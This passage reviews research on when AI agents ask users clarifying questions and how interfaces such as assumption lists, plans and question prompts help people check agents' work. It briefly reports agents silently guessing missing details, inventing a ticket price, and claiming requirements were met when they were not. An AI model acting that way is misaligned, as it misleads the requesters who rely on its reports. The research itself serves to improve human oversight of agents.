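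Ning and colleagues use two measures to distinguish asking often from asking when needed. Recall is the share of the necessary details that the agent asks for. Precision is the share of its requests that concern a necessary detail it has not already asked about. Suppose the agent needs two details and asks Jordan which restaurant and what time, but only one of those is a detail it needs. Its recall and precision are then both 50%. Claude Opus 5 had a recall of 44.2% and a precision of 65.8%.

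The researchers then made two of the models look for gaps and ask about them before starting work:

| Model and procedure | Tasks fully correct | Recall | Precision | Messages to the user per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, asks when it chooses | 39.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, questions first | 53.8% | 85.0% | 42.5% | 1.37 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, asks when it chooses | 26.2% | 21.2% | 70.6% | 0.21 |
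| Qwen3.8-27B, questions first | 35.4% | 69.0% | 60.9% | 0.84 |

Both models could find most of the gaps when they had to look for them, so their low recall at the start was not mainly due to a lack of ability. But they also asked more unnecessary questions when they had to look. More than half of Claude Sonnet 5's requests were now for something Jordan did not need to tell it.

With more of the history, the agent made better inferences and asked fewer unnecessary questions, but it did not ask for more of the details that only Jordan knew. Qwen3.8-27B's recall fell from 33.6% with no history to 21.2% with all of it. An agent with access to the consultant's calendar and old bookings may likewise become better at choosing hotels but less likely to ask about the flight home.

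Ning and colleagues read failed runs and found two ways agents fail to ask a necessary question. In a silent guess, the agent notices that a detail is missing and picks a value anyway. Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking and then decided against it. In a silent default, the agent never notices that there is a choice. One agent, told to book a round trip but given no dates, kept the dates the app had already filled in.

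Plan approval could help when the agent fills in a missing detail without telling the requester. The agent won't ask about a choice it hasn't noticed, but a plan that includes the travel dates at least gives the requester a chance to object.

The benchmark probably makes defaults look worse than they are. Its designers chose hidden values that differed from the app's default where possible, so that an agent could not succeed by luck. Real defaults often suit people, which is why apps have them. All the tasks also involve the same invented person.

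### Training an agent to ask

An agent that has to find gaps before every task asks too much, and one left to itself asks too little. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, published in October, trained a model to predict which questions would improve its results. They define the value of a question as a difference:

value of a question = average result if the agent asks it − average result if the agent carries on

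The result is the agent's task score, minus a penalty for the question if the benchmark sets one. An agent that continues without asking may still ask something later, so the formula measures only what the question adds to the agent's usual behaviour.

As with REVOIR, information alone does not make a question valuable. Suppose an agent has to guess the result of a coin toss. Learning the result of an unrelated die roll gives it more information than learning how the coin landed, because a die has six possible results and a coin has two, but only the coin's result improves the guess.

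To estimate a question's value, the researchers stop a simulated conversation and continue it several times, keeping the user's hidden goal the same. In some continuations the agent first asks the question and gets an answer, and in others it continues without asking. If the runs with the question score 0.8 on average and the others score 0.5, the question is worth 0.3.

These comparisons train the agent and a small added model, the controller, at the same time. The controller learns to predict a question's value from the conversation so far, while the agent learns from the individual runs. A run with the question that scored 0.9 is 0.4 above the average without it, so training makes the choices in that run more likely. Training makes the choices in a run that scored 0.4 less likely, because asking doesn't help if the agent then misuses the answer.

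The researchers repeat the comparisons as training continues, because a question becomes more valuable as the agent gets better at using answers and less valuable as it gets better at working alone. After training, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value and asks it only if that value is above zero.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, and tested it on four benchmarks. Its score on one set of travel tasks rose from 26.7% to 63.7%, while the best competing method reached 50.5%. They also tried choosing which questions the agent practised by the information each question brings instead of its predicted value. Scores were lower in all six comparisons, and in two of them they were lower than when choosing without any such guidance.

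Another benchmark, IN3, measures whether the agent knows when to ask. A decision counts as correct if the agent asks about a vague request or goes ahead with a complete one. If 60 out of 100 requests are vague, an agent that always asks will catch every vague request but score only 60%. Qwen3-4B decided correctly 65.7% of the time before training and 83.95% afterwards. Ordinary training on task results raised this only to 66.1%, so an agent can be trained on tasks without learning when to ask.

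Knowing that a request is vague is easier than finding out everything that is missing. On the same benchmark, the trained agent recovered 67.6% of the missing details, weighted by importance. On a third benchmark, AskBench, it correctly answered 48.4% of the questions with missing information but cleared up every missing point in only 34.9% of them.

### What simulated users leave out

The simulated users in these tests reply at once, know exactly what they want and never tire of questions. The tests therefore measure only whether the agent notices a gap, asks about it and uses the answer. AM-Bench and UnderSpecBench count the agent's questions but don't answer them, so they can't measure how it uses an answer.

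Researchers check their simulated users. Ning and colleagues read 89 questions and the simulated user's replies, and found that 86 replies were accurate and answered exactly what the agent had asked. In two of the other three, the simulated user made up an answer to an unnecessary question. The language model therefore nearly always followed its script, but this check doesn't show whether a person would give the same answers.

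Someone also has to write the missing detail into the script before the test begins, which excludes preferences that people discover only when they see the options, such as the traveller's wish for checked luggage. A simulated user can tell the agent that the hidden deadline is 19:00, but a real consultant might say "any time in the evening" and remember the drive in the dark only after the agent has bought the ticket.

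Another gap is the burden that questions place on the user. Huang and colleagues' training method doesn't penalize questions unless the benchmark does, so the controller can learn to ask one for a tiny improvement. At Claude Sonnet 5's rate of 1.37 messages per task, someone who gives an agent 30 tasks a day would get about 41 messages. The simulated user answers the last message as carefully as the first, but people pay less attention to security warnings and permission prompts as these repeat.

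Training on real people in the same way would be hard because the method needs several continuations from the same point with the same user, and a person who has answered a question cannot continue as if they had never heard it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether the method works with real users whose goals change.

Simulated users can also make a question look less useful than it is. iPrefBench and *LHAW* both instruct simulated users not to volunteer anything beyond the answer. A real consultant who is asked when they need to be home might reply, "Before dark, because I can't drive at night any more", and the agent could plan every later trip around that limit.

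## Trials of designs that draw out the requester's context

Real requesters forget things, skim and change their minds, whereas simulated users know their wishes and answer every question with equal care. Researchers have tested several alternatives to a simple yes-or-no approval with real people, including lists of the agent's assumptions, questions before the plan, contrasting options and prompts to think before accepting.

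### Ten wrong answers about an aquarium

Magentic-UI is a research system from Microsoft in which an agent works with a browser, files and code. Users can edit its plan, take over the browser and approve or refuse irreversible actions. In February 2026, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published three studies of how people check this agent's work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

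In the first study, participants ran three assigned tasks at the same time, then one of their own. One assigned task asked how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they went four times a year. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer, while one of nine attempts at ordering a pizza went wrong.

The most common error at the aquarium was guessing the youth price, which the agent did six times when it couldn't find the real one. Three participants noticed, but none found the right answer. Anyone with access to the aquarium's website could have caught this error.

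The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, and residency affects the price. The request didn't mention where they lived, so only the requester could tell whether this was right. Two participants noticed the assumption, one because Magentic-UI raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Both asked for resident prices, but the agent struggled to provide them.

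Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted the agent's default choices as correct unless a participant had specified something else, so neither the residency assumption nor the assumed date of the visit made an answer wrong by itself. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed each wanted a different calculation, one using the average price, one the highest price and one weekend prices only, so the same request had at least three right answers depending on who made it.

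A plan written before the agent opened the website could hardly have listed these choices. Half the participants wanted more clarifying questions, and two of them wanted the agent to save its questions for a single interruption. When the agent asked for permission to act, four participants wanted to suggest an alternative instead of just accepting or rejecting.

### Three ways to summarise the agent's work

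The agent's full log was long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three summaries by hand. The flowchart showed the main actions as linked boxes. The citation design was a short text with links to screenshots. The specification had a checklist of requirements and a list of assumptions.

In the second study, 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first, imagined returning to a task the agent had finished. They saw the agent's answer with one of the summaries and judged whether the answer was correct. They could also consult the full log.

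| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The specification did best, but it led the flowchart by only six judgements (15 out of 23 against 9 out of 23). Each summary also had its own tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so one unusually easy task could explain much of the difference. Participants also spent longest with the specification, and the extra time may have helped them.

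Participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. Six participants accepted a wrong answer at least once because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart shows that process but can hide a mistake within a step. Six participants praised the assumptions, and two used them to find errors.

### Better-organised, but no better at catching errors

The third study tested a new interface based on the specification. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the relevant part of the log. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with this interface and four with the ordinary log. Half of the answers were wrong.

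The counts in the second and third rows below follow from the percentages and average ratings that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Time taken to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
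| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants caught no more wrong answers with the new interface than with the ordinary log. The small gain in accuracy came from two right answers that people using the log had rejected. Participants found errors faster with the new interface, which could matter to someone who checks an agent's work every day.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary log, people were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so their doubt was a useful warning. With the new interface, they were about equally sure of both. The green check marks may be part of the reason. They were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got a check mark.

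Twelve people are too few to show whether the interface improves accuracy. The difference was a Hedges' g of 0.18, which is the gap between the two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the interface could have made accuracy moderately worse or much better. Many participants also redid the task themselves in the browser, which probably narrowed the difference between the two interfaces.

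The tasks also gave participants little chance to use the assumption list for what it is best suited to, which is catching assumptions that conflict with their own plans. The tasks came from a benchmark with fixed answers, in which the easiest option counts as correct. In a task about shipping prices, for example, the correct answer is for a parcel that is not going to a home address, because choosing a home address requires ticking a box. Participants had no parcel to send, so this assumption could not conflict with their plans.

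Half the participants thought the assumptions would be more useful in everyday life than in the study. Three disagreed with some assumptions and would have changed them for a task of their own. The study is therefore fair evidence that an assumption list does not help much with ordinary errors, but it provides little evidence about requester-dependent failures.

By contrast, a tool that marks evidence on a web page can help with facts that anyone could check. In *PageGuide* (2026), a browser extension of this kind raised the accuracy of people's checks from 65% to 77%. It could mark a landing time for the consultant, but not why that time is a problem.

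### Questions before the plan

An agent can also ask about preferences before it makes any choices. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested this with 388 people and GPT-4. For five minutes, the model asked each participant about one of three subjects: which articles they liked to read, when they thought it was acceptable to steal bread, or which email addresses a program should accept. It then predicted the participant's decisions on new cases.

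The score was the probability the model gave to the participant's actual answer. If it gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. For comparison, other participants described their preferences in a short paragraph, and the model predicted their answers from it.

The model tried yes-or-no questions, open questions and invented examples for the person to judge. In most comparisons, these methods led to better predictions than a written description. Yes-or-no questions did better than the description on all three subjects, although the difference on stealing bread could have been due to chance. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description.

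One participant wrote that email addresses should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. An agent that followed the written rule would have rejected an address this person wanted. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that people may not fully know their own preferences, especially on technical subjects.

### How many questions, and of what kind

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes Aporia, a programming tool built around yes-or-no questions. If a programmer asks for access rules on a website where researchers review papers, Aporia might ask, "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" The programmer can answer yes and add that authors' identities should be hidden from reviewers too. If the programmer instead read in a long plan that reviewers will be anonymous, they might agree and never think about the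 authors.

In early trials of Aporia, people found it tiring to write an answer to every question, so the researchers switched to yes-or-no questions with an optional comment. Too many questions at once overwhelmed people and too few left them waiting, so Aporia shows five at a time. It keeps the answers in a list that the programmer can edit, and writes tests to check that the program follows them.

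Fourteen programmers then spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with Claude Code, both using the same AI model. With Aporia, participants made about three times as many design decisions, and nine said it raised points they had not considered. Four found some questions irrelevant, and one of the four called some too detailed and others too obvious.

Afterwards, participants described from memory what their program did. On average, 4.7% of the rules they described contradicted the program when they had used Aporia, compared with 12.1% when they had used Claude Code. During the survey after using Claude Code, one participant realised that they had approved the plan too carelessly.

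These tasks had no single right answer, so participants could follow their own judgement, as real requesters do. But the result shows that they had a better understanding of what the program did, not necessarily that they liked it more. Aporia also combined questions with an editable list and tests, so the study can't show how much the questions contributed.

In a preliminary study in *When and How to Ask* (2026), no single kind of question worked well at every stage of a conversation. Early on, people getting recommendations mostly chose questions about attributes, such as price, over questions about particular items. According to *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025), survey research has found that a fixed list of answers can steer people away from what they would otherwise say, but that open questions can take more effort.

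*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) compared an interview by a language model with a structured form as ways for people to describe the social media feed they wanted. The interview took longer but required no more mental effort. People also felt less frustrated and less rushed with the interview, although both feelings were rare with either method.

When to ask also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* gives the example of an agent that takes 30 actions to build a quarterly report before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. But an agent can ask early and keep working. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that submits a question, carries on with anything that doesn't depend on the answer, and withdraws the question if it finds the answer in existing records first. This could suit a requester who supervises several agents and answers their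 questions between meetings.

### Questions and plans in current products

Commercial products such as Gemini on Android and Claude Code already combine planning with questions, but Kasibatla and colleagues say Claude Code asks clarifying questions only sporadically. They also describe Kiro, another coding assistant, which writes design documents for developers to review alongside the code.

Requesters may still miss the important choice when an agent asks them questions and shows them a plan. Kasibatla and colleagues cite studies in which programmers struggled to check code against a plan and lost track of their own decisions in long prose.

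### People check less after answering

Questions can also change how carefully people read what comes next. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Half answered two questions about their preferences before they saw a recommendation, while the others saw one straight away. Each person got one sound recommendation and two that broke a requirement displayed on the screen.

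| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Sound recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty recommendations where the person named the fault | 38% | 30% |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance. As designers hope, the questions made people feel better understood and ask less often for changes to suit their preferences. But people also accepted more faulty recommendations.

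Acceptance rose by about the same amount for sound and faulty recommendations, so people could still tell them apart about as well as before. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake can do. In the earlier example, four out of five plans are good and worth 10 each, and the rest lose 30 each. If every requested change counts as a rejection, these acceptance rates give an average value of about 2.5 without questions and 3.0 with them. If a bad plan loses 50, the averages are about 1.0 and 0.9. This calculation leaves out any improvement the answers make to the plan.

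People were more likely to miss faults close to something they had been asked about, accepting 60% of faulty recommendations when the fault was in a part covered by a question and 43% when it was elsewhere. For example, the assistant might ask whether someone wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend a self-install lock that would arrive after the deadline. Likewise, if an agent asks the consultant whether they want an aisle or a window seat, they may feel the return flight is settled before they have checked when it lands.

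Zheng and colleagues can't separate the effect of answering questions from the effect of seeing a recommendation tailored to the answers. Participants also didn't have to use the lock or take the trip. The faults violated written requirements, so the study doesn't measure how often people miss conflicts with their unstated wishes.

### Wishes that need an example

People can't always answer a question when it is first asked. In *Beyond expert users*, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater and considered ten features, such as neckline and material. For each feature, they could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody could state a preference for all ten straight away.

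When people asked for examples, they went on to state a preference 85% of the time, compared with 75% after an explanation. Economists distinguish between search features, which buyers can judge without help, experience features, which they have to see or try, and credence features, which they need expert knowledge to judge. No feature except gender fell into the same category for everyone, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of what to ask and what to show.

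The study counted any written preference as a success. It didn't test whether people would keep that preference after wearing the sweater, or whether the examples had steered them. Still, in the first study of Magentic-UI, seven of the 12 people similarly changed their goal after seeing partial or complete results. Five of them added dishes to their order after seeing the menu.

### Showing paths the agent did not take

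Even people who know what they want may not realise that the agent had alternatives. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for a school trip. The teacher checks the website, the price and the budget, then tells the agent to buy the tickets. On arrival, the teacher has to pay a surcharge because the agent assumed all the children lived in the state. The page contained no errors, and the teacher had no reason to think about residency.

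The researchers tested whether alternatives help by showing 48 people AI-generated data analyses. Data analysis suits this test because reasonable choices, such as which outliers to leave out, can lead to very different results. Participants estimated the answer, saw one or more analyses, then estimated it again. When they saw only one, it was defensible but had an extreme result.

The researchers measured how far this result pulled people's estimates, using a statistic called the weight of advice:

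weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first estimates 20, sees a result of 80 and changes their estimate to 50, they have given the result a weight of 0.5. People who saw several analyses gave less weight to the extreme result and ended up closer to the median of all the reasonable analyses. They rarely thought of alternative choices unprompted. Reading several analyses took more mental effort, and showing nine instead of three brought little further benefit.

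This is good evidence that a single result anchors people, even when that result is valid. But the middle of the range counted as a sensible outcome in the experiment, which may be wrong for an agent's requester. The consultant needs the earlier flight even if nine out of ten travellers prefer the later one. Participants also weren't asked to pick the path that suited their own circumstances.

People can also pick the wrong plan from a pair. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025), people used AI-written plans to answer multi-step questions and chose which of two plans they thought would help more. The plans they preferred were not reliably the more helpful ones. An agent should therefore contrast the consequences of its options, such as price and landing time, instead of asking which plan looks better.

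### Judging before seeing the agent's answer

Another approach is to have people commit to their own decision before they see the AI's advice. This is one form of what designers call cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think before they go on. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that cognitive forcing designs reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did, though people liked the most effective designs least.

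Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who get less enjoyment from demanding thought.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, applied the idea to plans. In their experiment, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error. After a first assessment, participants had to do one of the following before they could give their feedback:

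- identify an assumption behind at least one step, from a list or in their own words
- choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed
- do both
- click a "Proceed" button

People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty plans least often, and those who considered a changed or failed step accepted them most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group that only clicked a button. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group were less than half those in the button group. This conflicts with the unadjusted figures, in which the assumptions group was the most accurate.

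Ghosh and colleagues recommend prompts about assumptions, but their results don't establish that these work better than no prompt. In separate interviews with 12 people, one participant used the prompt to notice that a plan favoured one stakeholder's view, though the task hadn't called for that. Noticing such a choice might help a requester, but the researchers counted participants' feedback as accurate only if it matched the planted errors.

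A requester can form a judgement first without solving the task. The consultant could write "home before dark" before opening the plan, then check the landing time against it. This would take a few seconds, but it works only for wishes the requester thinks of unprompted.

### Who chooses what to show

An assumption list can include only choices that the agent recognises as choices. Magentic-UI consistently assumed that visitors to the Seattle Children's Museum lived in Washington and that visitors to the Seattle Aquarium did not, so it could make contradictory assumptions about the same family. The museum showed all its prices on one page, while the aquarium required residents to tick a box. The agent seems to have followed the easiest path through each website.

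Two participants in the third Magentic-UI study suspected that something was missing when the agent listed few or no assumptions. A less suspicious reader may take a short list to mean that little is uncertain, but listing every small choice would make the important one hard to find. One participant suggested sorting assumptions by importance, but the agent would have to judge importance without knowing about the consultant's eyesight.

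Too many questions also tire people. *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025) describes how overwhelmed respondents give up or answer faster and less well. If an agent asks the consultant about the seat, the meal and the luggage before the landing time, the consultant may give the least careful answer about the landing time, which matters most.

### Remembering answers and undoing actions

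An agent that remembers earlier answers, such as the consultant's wish to avoid night driving, can ask fewer questions. In the study by Wu and colleagues, even one to four earlier decisions improved predictions of what a person would allow.

*Agentic Path Maps*, by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, points out three problems with such memory. It never covers everything relevant, it raises privacy concerns, and it can fail when circumstances suddenly change. For example, the consultant's eyesight may recover, or a colleague may offer to drive. An agent can reduce the last problem by stating a remembered preference as an assumption: "I avoided late arrivals because you told me in March that you don't drive after dark." The consultant can correct a stated assumption more easily than one the agent applies silently.

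If an action is easy to reverse, the agent may not need to ask. It could hold a free reservation on the 20:05 flight, show it to the consultant and change it on request. This also works when people don't know what they want until they see something concrete. Four participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to go back to a particular step, change it and let the agent continue from there.

But requesters can undo only what they notice in time. Free cancellation for 24 hours protects the consultant only if they think about the flight's landing time within that day. Even if the teacher's tickets had been free to cancel, nobody would have noticed the residency assumption until the class reached the aquarium. A reversible action gives the requester more time to find the deciding choice, but the agent still has to show them that choice.

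### Rewriting one approval request

The agent in Copenhagen might ask the consultant, "Return flight to Copenhagen, evening of 14 May. Approve?" Nothing in this request would remind them of the drive home. The agent could instead write:

> I found two return flights after your meeting. One leaves at 17:40 and lands at 20:30, and the other leaves at 20:05, lands at 22:55 and is £60 cheaper. I chose the later one because I assumed the lower fare matters more to you than getting home earlier. Which should I book, or does neither suit you? I can't get a refund after booking.

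This version is only a little longer, but it gives the landing times, a real alternative and the assumption behind the choice. The consultant can ask for something else without cancelling the trip, and knows that this is the time to object. Choices that are easy to change later, such as the seat, can wait.

The agent can write this without knowing about the eye operation, as long as it recognises that it gave up an earlier arrival to save money. If it had looked only at the cheapest flight, it would have had no second flight to show. So before asking, it should look for at least one option that differs in something other than price.
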